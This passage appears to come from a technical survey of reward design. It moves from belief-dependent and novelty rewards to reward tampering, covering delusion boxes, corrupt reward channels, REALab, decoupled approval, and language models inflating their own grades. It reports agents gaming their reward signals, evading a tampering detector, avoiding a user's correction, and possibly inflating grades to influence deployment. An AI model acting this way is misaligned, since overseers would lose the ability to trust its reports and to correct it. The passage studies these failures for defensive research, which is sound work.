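The average estimate of ω was 0.46, so reaching the goal counted for nearly half of the reward. An experimenter who treated the points as the whole reward would be modelling a different problem from the one the participants were solving. Whether a fractal image is rewarding depends on the current goal, so the modeller can restore the Markov property by adding that goal to the state, which is no harder than it was for hunger.

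### Rewards for being certain

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner only wants to know whether the room is clean, and considers either answer equally useful. An ordinary POMDP can't express this aim. It assigns a reward to each state and action, so the expected reward for a belief b is an average over the states:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

If the robot should get 1 for being sure that the room is clean and 1 for being sure that it is dirty, then R must be 1 in both states. A robot with no idea about the room would then also get 1.

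Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, solve this by letting ρ be any function of the belief and the action. They call the result a ρ-POMDP. To reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty, a designer can use

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of states. This is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, or the number of bits that the agent knows about the state. For the cleaning robot it is 0 at a belief of 0.5, about 0.28 at 0.8 and 1 at certainty.

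In their example, the agent has to find out where an object is hidden. With four equally likely places, the agent starts with a reward of 0. It gets 0.42 after finding one place empty, 1 after two, and the maximum of 2 after three. By then it has located the object without seeing it, so it would get nothing from a reward given only for looking in the right place.

Araya-López and colleagues discuss the objection that information is only a means to an end. A doctor wants to be certain of a diagnosis to treat the patient correctly, and an ordinary POMDP can represent this with a reward for a correct final guess. The researchers answer that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. Someone who sends a robot to watch or explore an area may not know what it will find, and so can't say in advance what the findings will be worth.

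Most of the paper shows that existing planners can handle the change. A standard POMDP planner represents the value function with a set of planes, where the value of a belief is the height of the highest plane there. This works because the value function is convex, so a mixture of two beliefs is never worth more than the weighted average of their values. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function stays convex if ρ is convex, as it is in the formula above. The planner can therefore approximate ρ from below with planes that touch it at selected beliefs. If this approximation is off by at most ε, the values change by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε for a discount factor of 0.9.

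A reward for certainty doesn't specify how the agent should become certain. In the room described at the start, sweeping always leaves the floor clean, so a robot with no reward except ρ could sweep at every step and always be certain of the state without using its camera. A robot with a wrong model of the room could be certain but mistaken and still receive the full reward. The designer has to supply an accurate model and make sure that the agent can't simplify the world more easily than it can observe it.

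Here the belief becomes the state, and the Markov property holds because the next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the new observation. However, a problem with two states then has infinitely many possible beliefs. Convexity makes this manageable, but rewards based on memory generally lack a similar property.

### Novelty, prediction error and the noisy TV

Keramati and Gutkin leave novelty out of their theory because it doesn't correspond to a regulated quantity. Programs often receive rewards for novelty, though, usually to make them explore when task rewards are rare. A common formula gives a reward of 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state. Metoyer, for example, gave some agents a small reward of this form, where N was the number of times the agent had seen a view during the current episode.

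Unlike the fall in drive, this reward can add up without limit even if the agent keeps visiting the same state, though the total grows more and more slowly. A hundred visits to one state earn about 18.6 in total, compared with 100 for visiting a hundred different states, so an agent still does much better by going somewhere new.

Counting works poorly when the agent sees camera images, because almost every image differs slightly from earlier ones. Instead, the agent can train a network to predict its next observation and receive a reward equal to the size of the network's error. Familiar situations become predictable and stop being rewarding, so the agent looks for unfamiliar ones.

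Rewarding curiosity goes wrong when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. Metoyer recounts that Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a "noisy TV" and an action to change the channel. The TV drastically slowed learning, though some agents still eventually collected the task's reward.

An agent that maximises prediction error will come to prefer a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random to a door that always opens when pushed, even after it has learned everything there is to learn about both. The best prediction for the screen is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every step, while the error for the door falls to 0.

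Counts would keep the agent from watching a TV with thirty fixed channels indefinitely, since each channel would soon become familiar, but static would keep giving it the full reward of 1 because every image is new.

A third option is to reward learning progress, defined as the fall in prediction error. For a single repeated prediction, the intermediate errors cancel, as intermediate drive levels do when falls in drive are rewarded, so the undiscounted sum of rewards is the first error minus the last. An agent that first guessed 0 or 1 for the random screen could lower its expected error from 0.5 to 0.25 by learning to predict 0.5. It could expect to earn 0.25 in total for this, and nothing afterwards. But real errors fluctuate between observations, so a designer would have to average them, and the agent might be rewarded for chance improvements.

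### Putting memory into the state

If the reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a room, including the current visit, the agent receives 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second and 0.58 on the third. No function of only the room and the action can produce all three rewards. The number of past visits helps predict the next reward even when the current room is known, so the Markov property fails.

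Adding the visit counts to the state restores the Markov property. If the state records that the agent has entered the kitchen twice, the next entry earns 0.58 and raises the count to three, whatever happened before. The state must include the counts for every room, because the other rooms' counts determine what the agent can earn by going there later.

This makes the number of possible states very large. For example, a hundred visits can be spread over ten rooms in about 4.3 trillion ways. Araya-López and colleagues reject a similar fix for their problem, arguing that adding the whole history to the state leads to a combinatorial explosion.

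Counts cause a problem beyond size because, unlike hunger, they only go up. Unless the designer resets them, the agent never enters the same enlarged state twice. An agent that learns a separate value for each state could then never use what it had learned. It would have to generalise, for instance by treating a count of 50 much like a count of 51.

A designer can instead leave the counts out and accept that the reward for each room drifts. The agent's estimates then lag behind, so it may keep returning to a room because of rewards it earned there earlier but can no longer get.

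Restoring the Markov property is harder still when the reward depends on the weights of a learning network. If the reward is the network's prediction error, the next reward depends on what the network predicts now, and therefore on every weight. The state then has to include all the weights and anything else that affects the next update, such as stored training examples or the running averages that many optimisers keep.

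In principle, the state can always include the agent's internal numbers that the reward depends on, because they are all in the computer's memory. In practice, a network with a million weights adds a million continuous variables to the state, and a policy that used this state would need them as inputs. To plan ahead, the agent would have to work out how each possible observation would change its predictor, and how the changed predictor would alter its later rewards.

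If the policy and the predictor share some layers, the policy's weights also become part of the state. An MDP assumes that the policy can vary while the problem stays fixed, but here changing the policy also changes the state, so the modeller can no longer cleanly separate the policy from the problem.

When the predictor changes slowly, the policy may adapt faster than the rewards drift. It then faces an almost fixed reward function at any given time, so the designer can leave the predictor's weights out of the state. This is an approximation, and guarantees that assume a fixed MDP may not hold.

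### A different reward for a limited agent

Given these difficulties, a designer needs a good reason to add a novelty reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that an agent with limited memory or computing power can score higher on the designer's objective reward, which measures how well the agent is doing, if it tries to maximise a different, internal reward. In the terms used here, the designer deliberately makes the received reward differ from the intended reward.

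Their test environment is a grid of nine cells, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent, a simulated bird, eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

In one experiment, the agent observed its own location and whether it was hungry, but could see the worm only when they were in the same cell. It learned a model of the grid as if these observations were the full state, and planned far ahead with that model. It had no record of which corridors it had recently checked.

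Sorg and colleagues then gave the agent an internal reward with two parts, one for eating and one equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. They searched for the weights that led the agent to eat the most worms and found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second part, so the best internal reward mostly favored actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place.

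The results are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each. The totals in the last column follow from the rates.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acts at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Maximises the best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent with the designer's reward did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because its model predicted food where it had eaten before, while the next worm always appeared somewhere else. With the internal reward, the agent moved through the corridors systematically and ate about 65% as many worms as the agent in the last row, which maintained a belief state.

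In this comparison, the internal reward changes both the agent's aim and the information it receives. The second part of the reward depends on the agent's history, which the agent's state does not include. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the different aim.

Another experiment avoids this problem because the agent could see everything, including the worm. The worm could be up to eight steps away, but the agent could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. An agent that planned eight steps or more did as well with the designer's reward as with any other. An agent that couldn't plan acted at random under both. Between these extremes the internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning would have. The agent didn't need to remember past actions to choose the best action here, so the benefit came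 from giving it something to pursue when the worm was too far away to figure in its plans.

Sorg and colleagues found their internal rewards by simulating the agent in the same environment they later used to test it, and they designed that environment to expose the agent's limits. The experiments therefore show that a different reward can help, but they are weaker evidence of how easily a designer could find one for an unfamiliar environment. Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that the benefit disappears for agents without limits, which is consistent with the result for agents that planned eight steps ahead.

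A reward that suits a limited agent may not suit a more capable one. In the first experiment, a worm was worth 0.147 to the agent, while an action it had not taken for a long time was worth nearly 0.989. If the designer gave this agent a better view of the grid and kept the same reward, it might see exactly where the worm was and still gain more from walking around the other corridors.

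## When the agent can change the signal it is judged by

The fifth assumption is that the agent can affect its reward only by doing the task better or worse. It fails for the cleaning robot when the robot's points come from its own camera. For example, say the robot is in a dirty room for a single step and can either clean the room or cover the lens. A clean room is worth 1 point and a dirty one 0. Cleaning makes the room clean but subtracts 0.2 points. Covering the lens subtracts nothing, and a covered lens always registers as a clean room.

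The designer means to give a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for covering the lens, because covering it leaves the room dirty. But the camera recognises a clean room only 80% of the time, so the robot receives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average for cleaning and 1 for covering the lens. A robot that maximises the reward it receives will cover the lens.

A perfect camera wouldn't change this, since cleaning would still earn only 0.8. Better planning or longer training would just make the robot more reliable at discovering that covering the lens earns 1. A penalty of more than 0.4 points for covering the lens would make cleaning the better option again, but the designer can impose it only if something other than the camera detects the cover.

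### Agents that rewrite their own percepts

A lens cover can produce only one false reading, but the agents in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) have complete control over their inputs. They are modelled on AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans to maximise its reward. A "delusion box" sits between each agent and its environment. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box, which applies the program to whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent.

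An agent that maximises reward will program the box to replace its reward with the maximum of 1. It is unsure only whether the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the reward per step that the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the full 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values. If the agent expects 0.6 without the box, as the cleaning robot does, the threshold is about 71%.

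Giving the agent a different aim doesn't necessarily stop it from using the box to change its observations. An agent that tries to reach a goal defined by its observations, and to do so as soon as possible, will have the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that gets a point for every correct prediction will have the box send something easy to predict.

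The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge by ruling out as many possible environments as it can. The observations it writes for itself are compatible with every environment that contains a delusion box, so it can't learn from them which of these it is in. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers only an agent that already knows the true environment, though they expect an agent that has to learn the environment to behave similarly.

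An agent that rewrites its reward can leave the rest of each percept unchanged and keep observing the world. This matters in a second model, where the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 once a trivial program has replaced it. Ring and Orseau show that the optimal agent then acts exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

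### Rewards that may be false everywhere

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe false rewards with a small addition to the MDP. A corrupt reward MDP has an intended reward Ṙ(s) for each state s and a corruption function C, which determines what the agent receives:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

For the cleaning robot, C turns every reward into 1 while the lens is covered. The same function can describe a software bug or a faulty sensor. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real program for a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Errors of this kind don't average out the way ordinary noise does.

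"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its regret, the intended reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start. The paper proves that if every intended reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, with a second world in which the intended reward of each state is 1 minus its original value. The second world has a different corruption function, which makes the received rewards the same as in the first. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so a higher intended reward in one world means a lower one in the other.

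For example, suppose cleaning has no cost, the camera makes no errors, and the robot receives 1 both for cleaning and for covering the lens. In one world only cleaning has intended value, and in the mirror world only covering does. A robot that cleans a fraction p of the time and covers the lens otherwise loses 1 − p per step in the first world and p in the second. Splitting its time equally minimizes its worst-case loss, which is then half a point per step. A robot that always does the same thing could lose a whole point per step.

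People would dismiss the mirror world because they know what cleaning is for, but the robot has only its observations and rewards. As with hidden rewards, two worlds with different best policies can produce identical data, even though the agent here sees a reward at every step.

Assumptions that limit the corruption don't always help. Suppose at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high intended rewards. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises its received reward with one that treats this reward as evidence about the intended reward. In a class of worlds that meets these assumptions and has ten potentially corrupt states, either agent can lose 0.9 points per step.

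The agent that treats rewards as evidence fails because it eventually settles on the state that seems best. In another world with the same received rewards, that state has the lowest intended reward, 0.1, and the state that looked worst has an intended reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt in that world, and nothing the agent sees reveals that they are. An agent can therefore reason correctly about its evidence and still settle on the state with the lowest intended reward. This is a worst case in a class of worlds constructed for the proof, so it doesn't predict how much a typical agent would lose.

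The problem arises because an ordinary agent can learn a state's reward only while it is in that state. For example, the robot can learn how good a covered lens is only while the lens is covered. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another.

Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives corrupt readings. If the readings from both states say that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. Without decoupling, each state gives a reading only of its own reward, so the agent sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Three of the four combinations of intended rewards are then still possible. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, an agent can trust the majority reading from more than 2q states, or the reading from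 a single state it knows to be safe.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "secure feedback assumption" for the standard assumption that the agent always receives the true reward. They argue that this is unrealistic for agents that share a world with whatever produces their feedback. For instance, an automated assistant that learns from user ratings might get its user hooked on games, because this would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

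Their model, the corrupt feedback MDP, extends the corrupt reward MDP to other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations or advice. One step runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k, for example "how good was that action?"
2. The feedback provider answers with the true feedback, δ(s, k).
3. The environment moves to a new state, s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

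The model also has an intended reward function, used only to evaluate the agent. The agent's designer chooses the feedback separately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is always the action just taken, and the feedback is the reward for it.

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world built on this model, in which the agent moves around and collects apples. The feedback provider records each number as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so the agent has no separate channel for rewards. The agent can push the blocks or pick them up. The provider repositions one block at every step, so moving that block falsifies only one reading. Moving the other block falsifies all later readings too.

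### Changing the reward function or its inputs

An agent can falsify its reward by changing the rule that computes it or by changing the information the rule receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the first reward function tampering and the second input tampering. Covering the lens is input tampering, because the rule still gives 1 point for a clean image. If the robot edited its code so that every image earned 1 point, it would be tampering with the reward function. Both methods give the robot the same score, but they call for different remedies.

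The paper illustrates reward function tampering with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. Two other squares store the points for a rock and for a diamond, and stepping on either one switches its value between −1 and +1. An ordinary optimal agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

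One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it doesn't score the plan with the new version. But if the agent takes later changes to its aims into account, it avoids the user, since a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects the function, and the agent collects diamonds.

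The second result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's behaviour, and that it score states of the world, not itself. The first requirement would fail if, for example, others could read the function, since the agent might then want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

This remedy wouldn't stop the cleaning robot from covering its lens, because its current reward function gives 1 point for a clean image, and a covered lens produces a clean image. To prevent this, the robot would have to apply the function to its model of the room instead of the image, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

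### Judging a different action from the one taken

Decoupled feedback can help even when the designer doesn't know how an agent might tamper. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn from approval. A supervisor rates an action in the current state, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore ignore future feedback and choose the action with the highest approval.

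If the supervisor rates the action that the agent has just taken, that action can inflate its own rating. Decoupled approval prevents this by drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other, which is the query. The learning rule then uses the rating to make the query more or less likely:

θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

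where k is the query and d is the rating that reaches the agent. This is the policy-gradient rule described earlier, with the query in place of the action taken and the rating in place of the return.

Suppose the supervisor rates cleaning at 0.8 and covering the lens at 0, and a covered lens adds 1 to the rating the robot receives. If the supervisor rates the action taken, cleaning gets 0.8 and covering gets 1, so the robot learns to cover the lens. Suppose instead that the robot takes each action half the time and independently picks which action to ask the supervisor to rate. The lens is then covered on half of the steps whichever action is rated, so tampering adds an average of 0.5 to both ratings. Cleaning averages 1.3 and covering averages 0.5, so the difference is still 0.8 and the robot learns to clean.

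The proof works the same way. If tampering adds an amount c that doesn't depend on the query, the average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second term splits into two averages because the query and the action taken are independent. Its last factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all queries add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. This leaves the update the agent would get without tampering.

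The assumption that tampering adds the same amount to every rating is strong. A covered lens might instead replace every rating with 1. In the example, cleaning would then get 0.9 on average and covering 0.5, so cleaning would still score higher, but the difference would shrink to 0.4. The difference would disappear if the robot covered the lens at every step.

The dangerous actions are those that improve only their own rating, such as leaving the supervisor a note that praises lens covers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption. They suspect decoupling may still work if the agent rarely tries them, but leave this open.

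They tested the method in REALab. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the number stored in the blocks was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
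| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent got its rewards directly from the simulator, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and its 6% tampering rate is a reasonable baseline for accidents. Training on approval, even without decoupling, achieved most of the reduction in tampering compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents trained on approval of the action they took ignored future feedback, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks and tampered only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to the baseline.

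A penalty for tampering can fail if the agent learns to evade the detector. The detector caught every previously unseen case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, which is harder than judging visible results. The agents also trained for around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Most agents were trained in only two runs, though the results varied little between runs. The experiments support the claim that decoupling reduces tampering when the ratings are good, but they don't show how to get good ratings.

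### A capped reward with a reset button

In all of these examples, tampering brings more reward than doing the task. A designer might try to prevent tampering by limiting how much reward it can bring. Metoyer tested this idea with the homeostatic reward described earlier, whose total can't exceed the agent's initial drive.

The agents played two grid games. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns between 0.1 and 1 point, and faster solutions earn more.

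The agents also had three other needs. New views slightly relieved the need to explore, picking up a key relieved the need to grasp, and opening a door relieved the need to open. The needs grew by a fixed amount per step. The initial drive was 0.75, so an agent could get at most 0.75 in reward from relief in an episode.

Metoyer then set one of the seven actions, which otherwise did nothing, to reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, since it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input but not the function itself. The agents learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for two million steps per run. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

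| Game and growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. With normalisation, a common step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience, agents that had only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised this to 20 at the slower growth rate, but when the agent could reset its needs, the homeostatic reward was worse than no extra reward.

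In DoorKey, the agents with the reset pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for an agent that chooses among the seven actions at random. Their other choices were also close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

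### Why the learner failed and not the objective

The cleaning robot maximizes the reward it receives by covering the lens, but an agent in Metoyer's games does not maximize its reward by giving up on the task. An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75 per episode. An agent that presses the reset once and then solves DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, earns about 0.98 for the task and slightly less than 0.75 from its needs, for a total of about 1.7 without discounting.

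Metoyer proves only that the reward from needs can't exceed 0.75. The claim that solving the task remains optimal also relies on a computation, made after the experiments, on 200 randomly generated layouts of each game. On every layout, some solution earned more than 0.75. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best solutions Metoyer found pressed the reset once or twice and earned at least 1.46 with discounting. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. A perfect optimiser would have used the reset and finished the task, so the agents' behaviour was not optimal under the reward function.

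Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent would press the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and earns nearly all of the 0.75. It rarely reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards for relief may drown out the occasional reward for success. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended in failure, only seven had made real progress on the task before declining. In the others, the agent found the goal by chance and never learned to return.

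A price on the reset brought the task back. Metoyer varied it in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on:

| Price per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On a smaller version of the grid, the optimal agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so the change in behaviour occurred in the range expected from theory. At a penalty of 0.1, an agent acting randomly would lose about 9 points per episode, far more than it could gain from relief. The agents still learned more slowly than those without a reset. As with the lens, the designer has to know about the tampering action to penalize it.

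Metoyer registered predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. In one case, Metoyer expected agents to keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1 and only 3 of 20 runs to succeed, but all 20 succeeded. Several other failed hypotheses concerned "farming", in which an agent without a reset repeatedly drops and picks up the key to relieve its need to grasp. Farming was common in DoorKey when needs grew quickly, occurring in 18 of 20 runs at a rate of 1/30 per step, although it earned less reward than solving the task. Metoyer expected it in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but none ended in farming. Metoyer also expected less farming when DoorKey agents started near the goal, but the change did not reduce it.

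The collapse with the free reset is too large and consistent to be chance, but it was observed in two simple games, with one learning algorithm and essentially one configuration. Changing how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour might change the result, since the failed agents behaved almost randomly. The comparison with the optimal policy also assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. A programming error hid door openings from the reward function during the first episode in each copy of the game. Metoyer doesn't know how much this affected training, though the limit of 0.75 holds regardless.

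### Whether a larger MDP is enough

One could argue that tampering requires no change to the theory. An MDP can include covering the lens as an action and record in the state whether the lens is covered, so that the received reward is an ordinary function of the state. It can even represent an agent rewriting its reward function, if the state records the current code. Uesato and colleagues note that standard algorithms in effect treat a corrupt feedback MDP as an MDP with the corrupted feedback as its reward, and successfully optimise that reward. On this view, the only failure is that the received reward does not match the intended one.

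This is correct as a claim about the definition of an MDP, which doesn't include the designer's intentions. But nobody can identify tampering from the larger MDP alone. The two mirror worlds have the same states, transitions and received rewards, so they are the same MDP, yet cleaning is right in one and wrong in the other. Everitt, Hutter and their colleagues likewise point out that nobody can detect reward function tampering from a standard MDP alone. Someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and under what conditions it is supposed to work. Decoupled approval also needs a distinction between the action taken and the action judged, which isn't part of a standard MDP.

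The reply is harder to defend for Ring and Orseau's second model. An MDP assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions according to its policy, but in their model the environment can replace the agent's code. A modeller would have to include the policy in the state, which makes the policy harder to separate from the problem, as it was for novelty rewards when the policy and the predictor shared layers.

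Metoyer's results also show that an agent can fail at the intended task even when the best policy for the reward it receives would complete it. With the extra reward for relieving needs, the best policy still completed the task on every layout tested, but PPO failed to find that policy when an easier source of reward was available from the first step.

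## Language models trained on their own grades

The cleaning robot has to cover a lens to falsify its reward, and the agents in REALab have to move a block. A language model that grades its own work only has to write a high number. Suppose a model reads a news article, writes a one-sentence summary and then writes "0.9" as its grade for the summary. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies what happens if that 0.9 is the reward.

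The grade is then an action, because the model generates it just as it generates the summary. It is also an observation, because it stays in the text the model reads before writing more. And it is the number the learning rule uses to change the model.

### The self-grading MDP

Africa and Ting start from a POMDP in which the received reward depends only on the observation, while the intended reward depends on the hidden state. Their self-grading MDP is a special case:

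- The state is the prompt and the text so far.
- An action is a pair (y, g), where y is the response and g is a grade between 0 and 1.
- The intended reward, R*(s, y), is the true quality of the response, measured for example against a correct answer.
- The received reward is g.

Suppose the model can write a careful summary with a true quality of 0.8 or a nonsensical one with a quality of 0. If it writes the careful summary and grades it honestly, it earns 0.8. If it gives itself a grade of 1, it earns 1 whichever summary it wrote, so the response y has no effect on the received reward. In the terms used earlier, the model chooses its reward instead of computing it.

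### Why the top grade wins

Africa and Ting prove a lemma about any POMDP of the more general kind, with rewards between 0 and 1. It has three conditions:

1. Some action, a_w, brings an expected received reward of 1 in every state.
2. Task-focused actions, which affect the observation only by changing the state, bring an expected received reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.
3. The action a_w is available in every state.

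The lemma concludes that a_w is better than any task-focused action, whatever the discount factor γ. The proof goes as follows:

1. An agent that always chooses a_w has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
2. No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. The best achievable return is therefore 1/(1 − γ) from every state.
3. An agent that takes a task-focused action now and acts optimally afterwards gets at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ).
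4. An agent that takes a_w now and acts optimally afterwards gets 1 + γ/(1 − γ).
5. The difference is at least 1 − r_task, which is greater than 0.

With γ = 0.9 and an honest grade of 0.2, for example, the two returns are 10 and 9.2.

The result depends on the assumption that a_w always brings the full reward and never becomes unavailable. The future is then worth the same whatever the agent does now, so only the immediate rewards matter. If a checker ended the run after the first inflated grade, a_w would bring a return of 1, while honest grades of 0.2 at every step would bring 2. The condition that r_task is below 1 only rules out ties, since a model with perfect answers could honestly give itself a 1.

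In the self-grading MDP, the lemma predicts that grades will be inflated, but not that answers will be bad. Good and bad answers earn the same reward if both are graded 1, so the quality of the answers depends on what the model could do before training and on how training happens to change the model.

### What two models did with their grades

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They used REINFORCE, with a moving average of past rewards as the baseline.

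The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and the reward came from an outside measure. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure and the grade did not affect it. In the self-grade condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, and in both the learning rule adjusted the probabilities of the answer and the grade, so any difference between them comes from the source of the reward.

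On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards, its accuracy was about 0.20. Its self-grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they were the reward and by about 0.55 when training ignored them. More than half of the excess was therefore present without any incentive to grade generously, and making the grade the reward added about 0.37.

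On film reviews, grades that served as the reward exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. When training didn't use the grades, they were roughly right or too low on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work has a lower expected reward there, which makes a guaranteed reward more attractive early in training. Another, simpler reason may be that grades can't exceed 1, so a model that is usually right has little room to inflate them.

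Mistral was an exception on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that more capable models may treat task success and inflated grades as separate sources of reward that add up. But the grade was the whole reward, so a correct sum could not add anything to a grade of 1. A simpler explanation is that right and wrong answers earned the same reward when both were graded 1, so if Mistral could already add single digits, nothing in the reward pushed it to stop answering correctly.

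The figures for summarisation also depend on ROUGE, which Africa and Ting used as the ground truth. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a faithful summary in different words gets a low score. A model that gave a decent summary 0.7 could look badly overconfident on this scale. The 0.55 may partly reflect a mismatch between the model's scale and ROUGE's, but the difference between the conditions is more reliable because both were scored with ROUGE.

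Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two fairly small models on three tasks, with the simplest kind of manipulation. They also warn that ignoring the grade may not be enough for a model that understands what else its grades affect. Such a model might, for example, inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### Rewarding answers that a judge accepts

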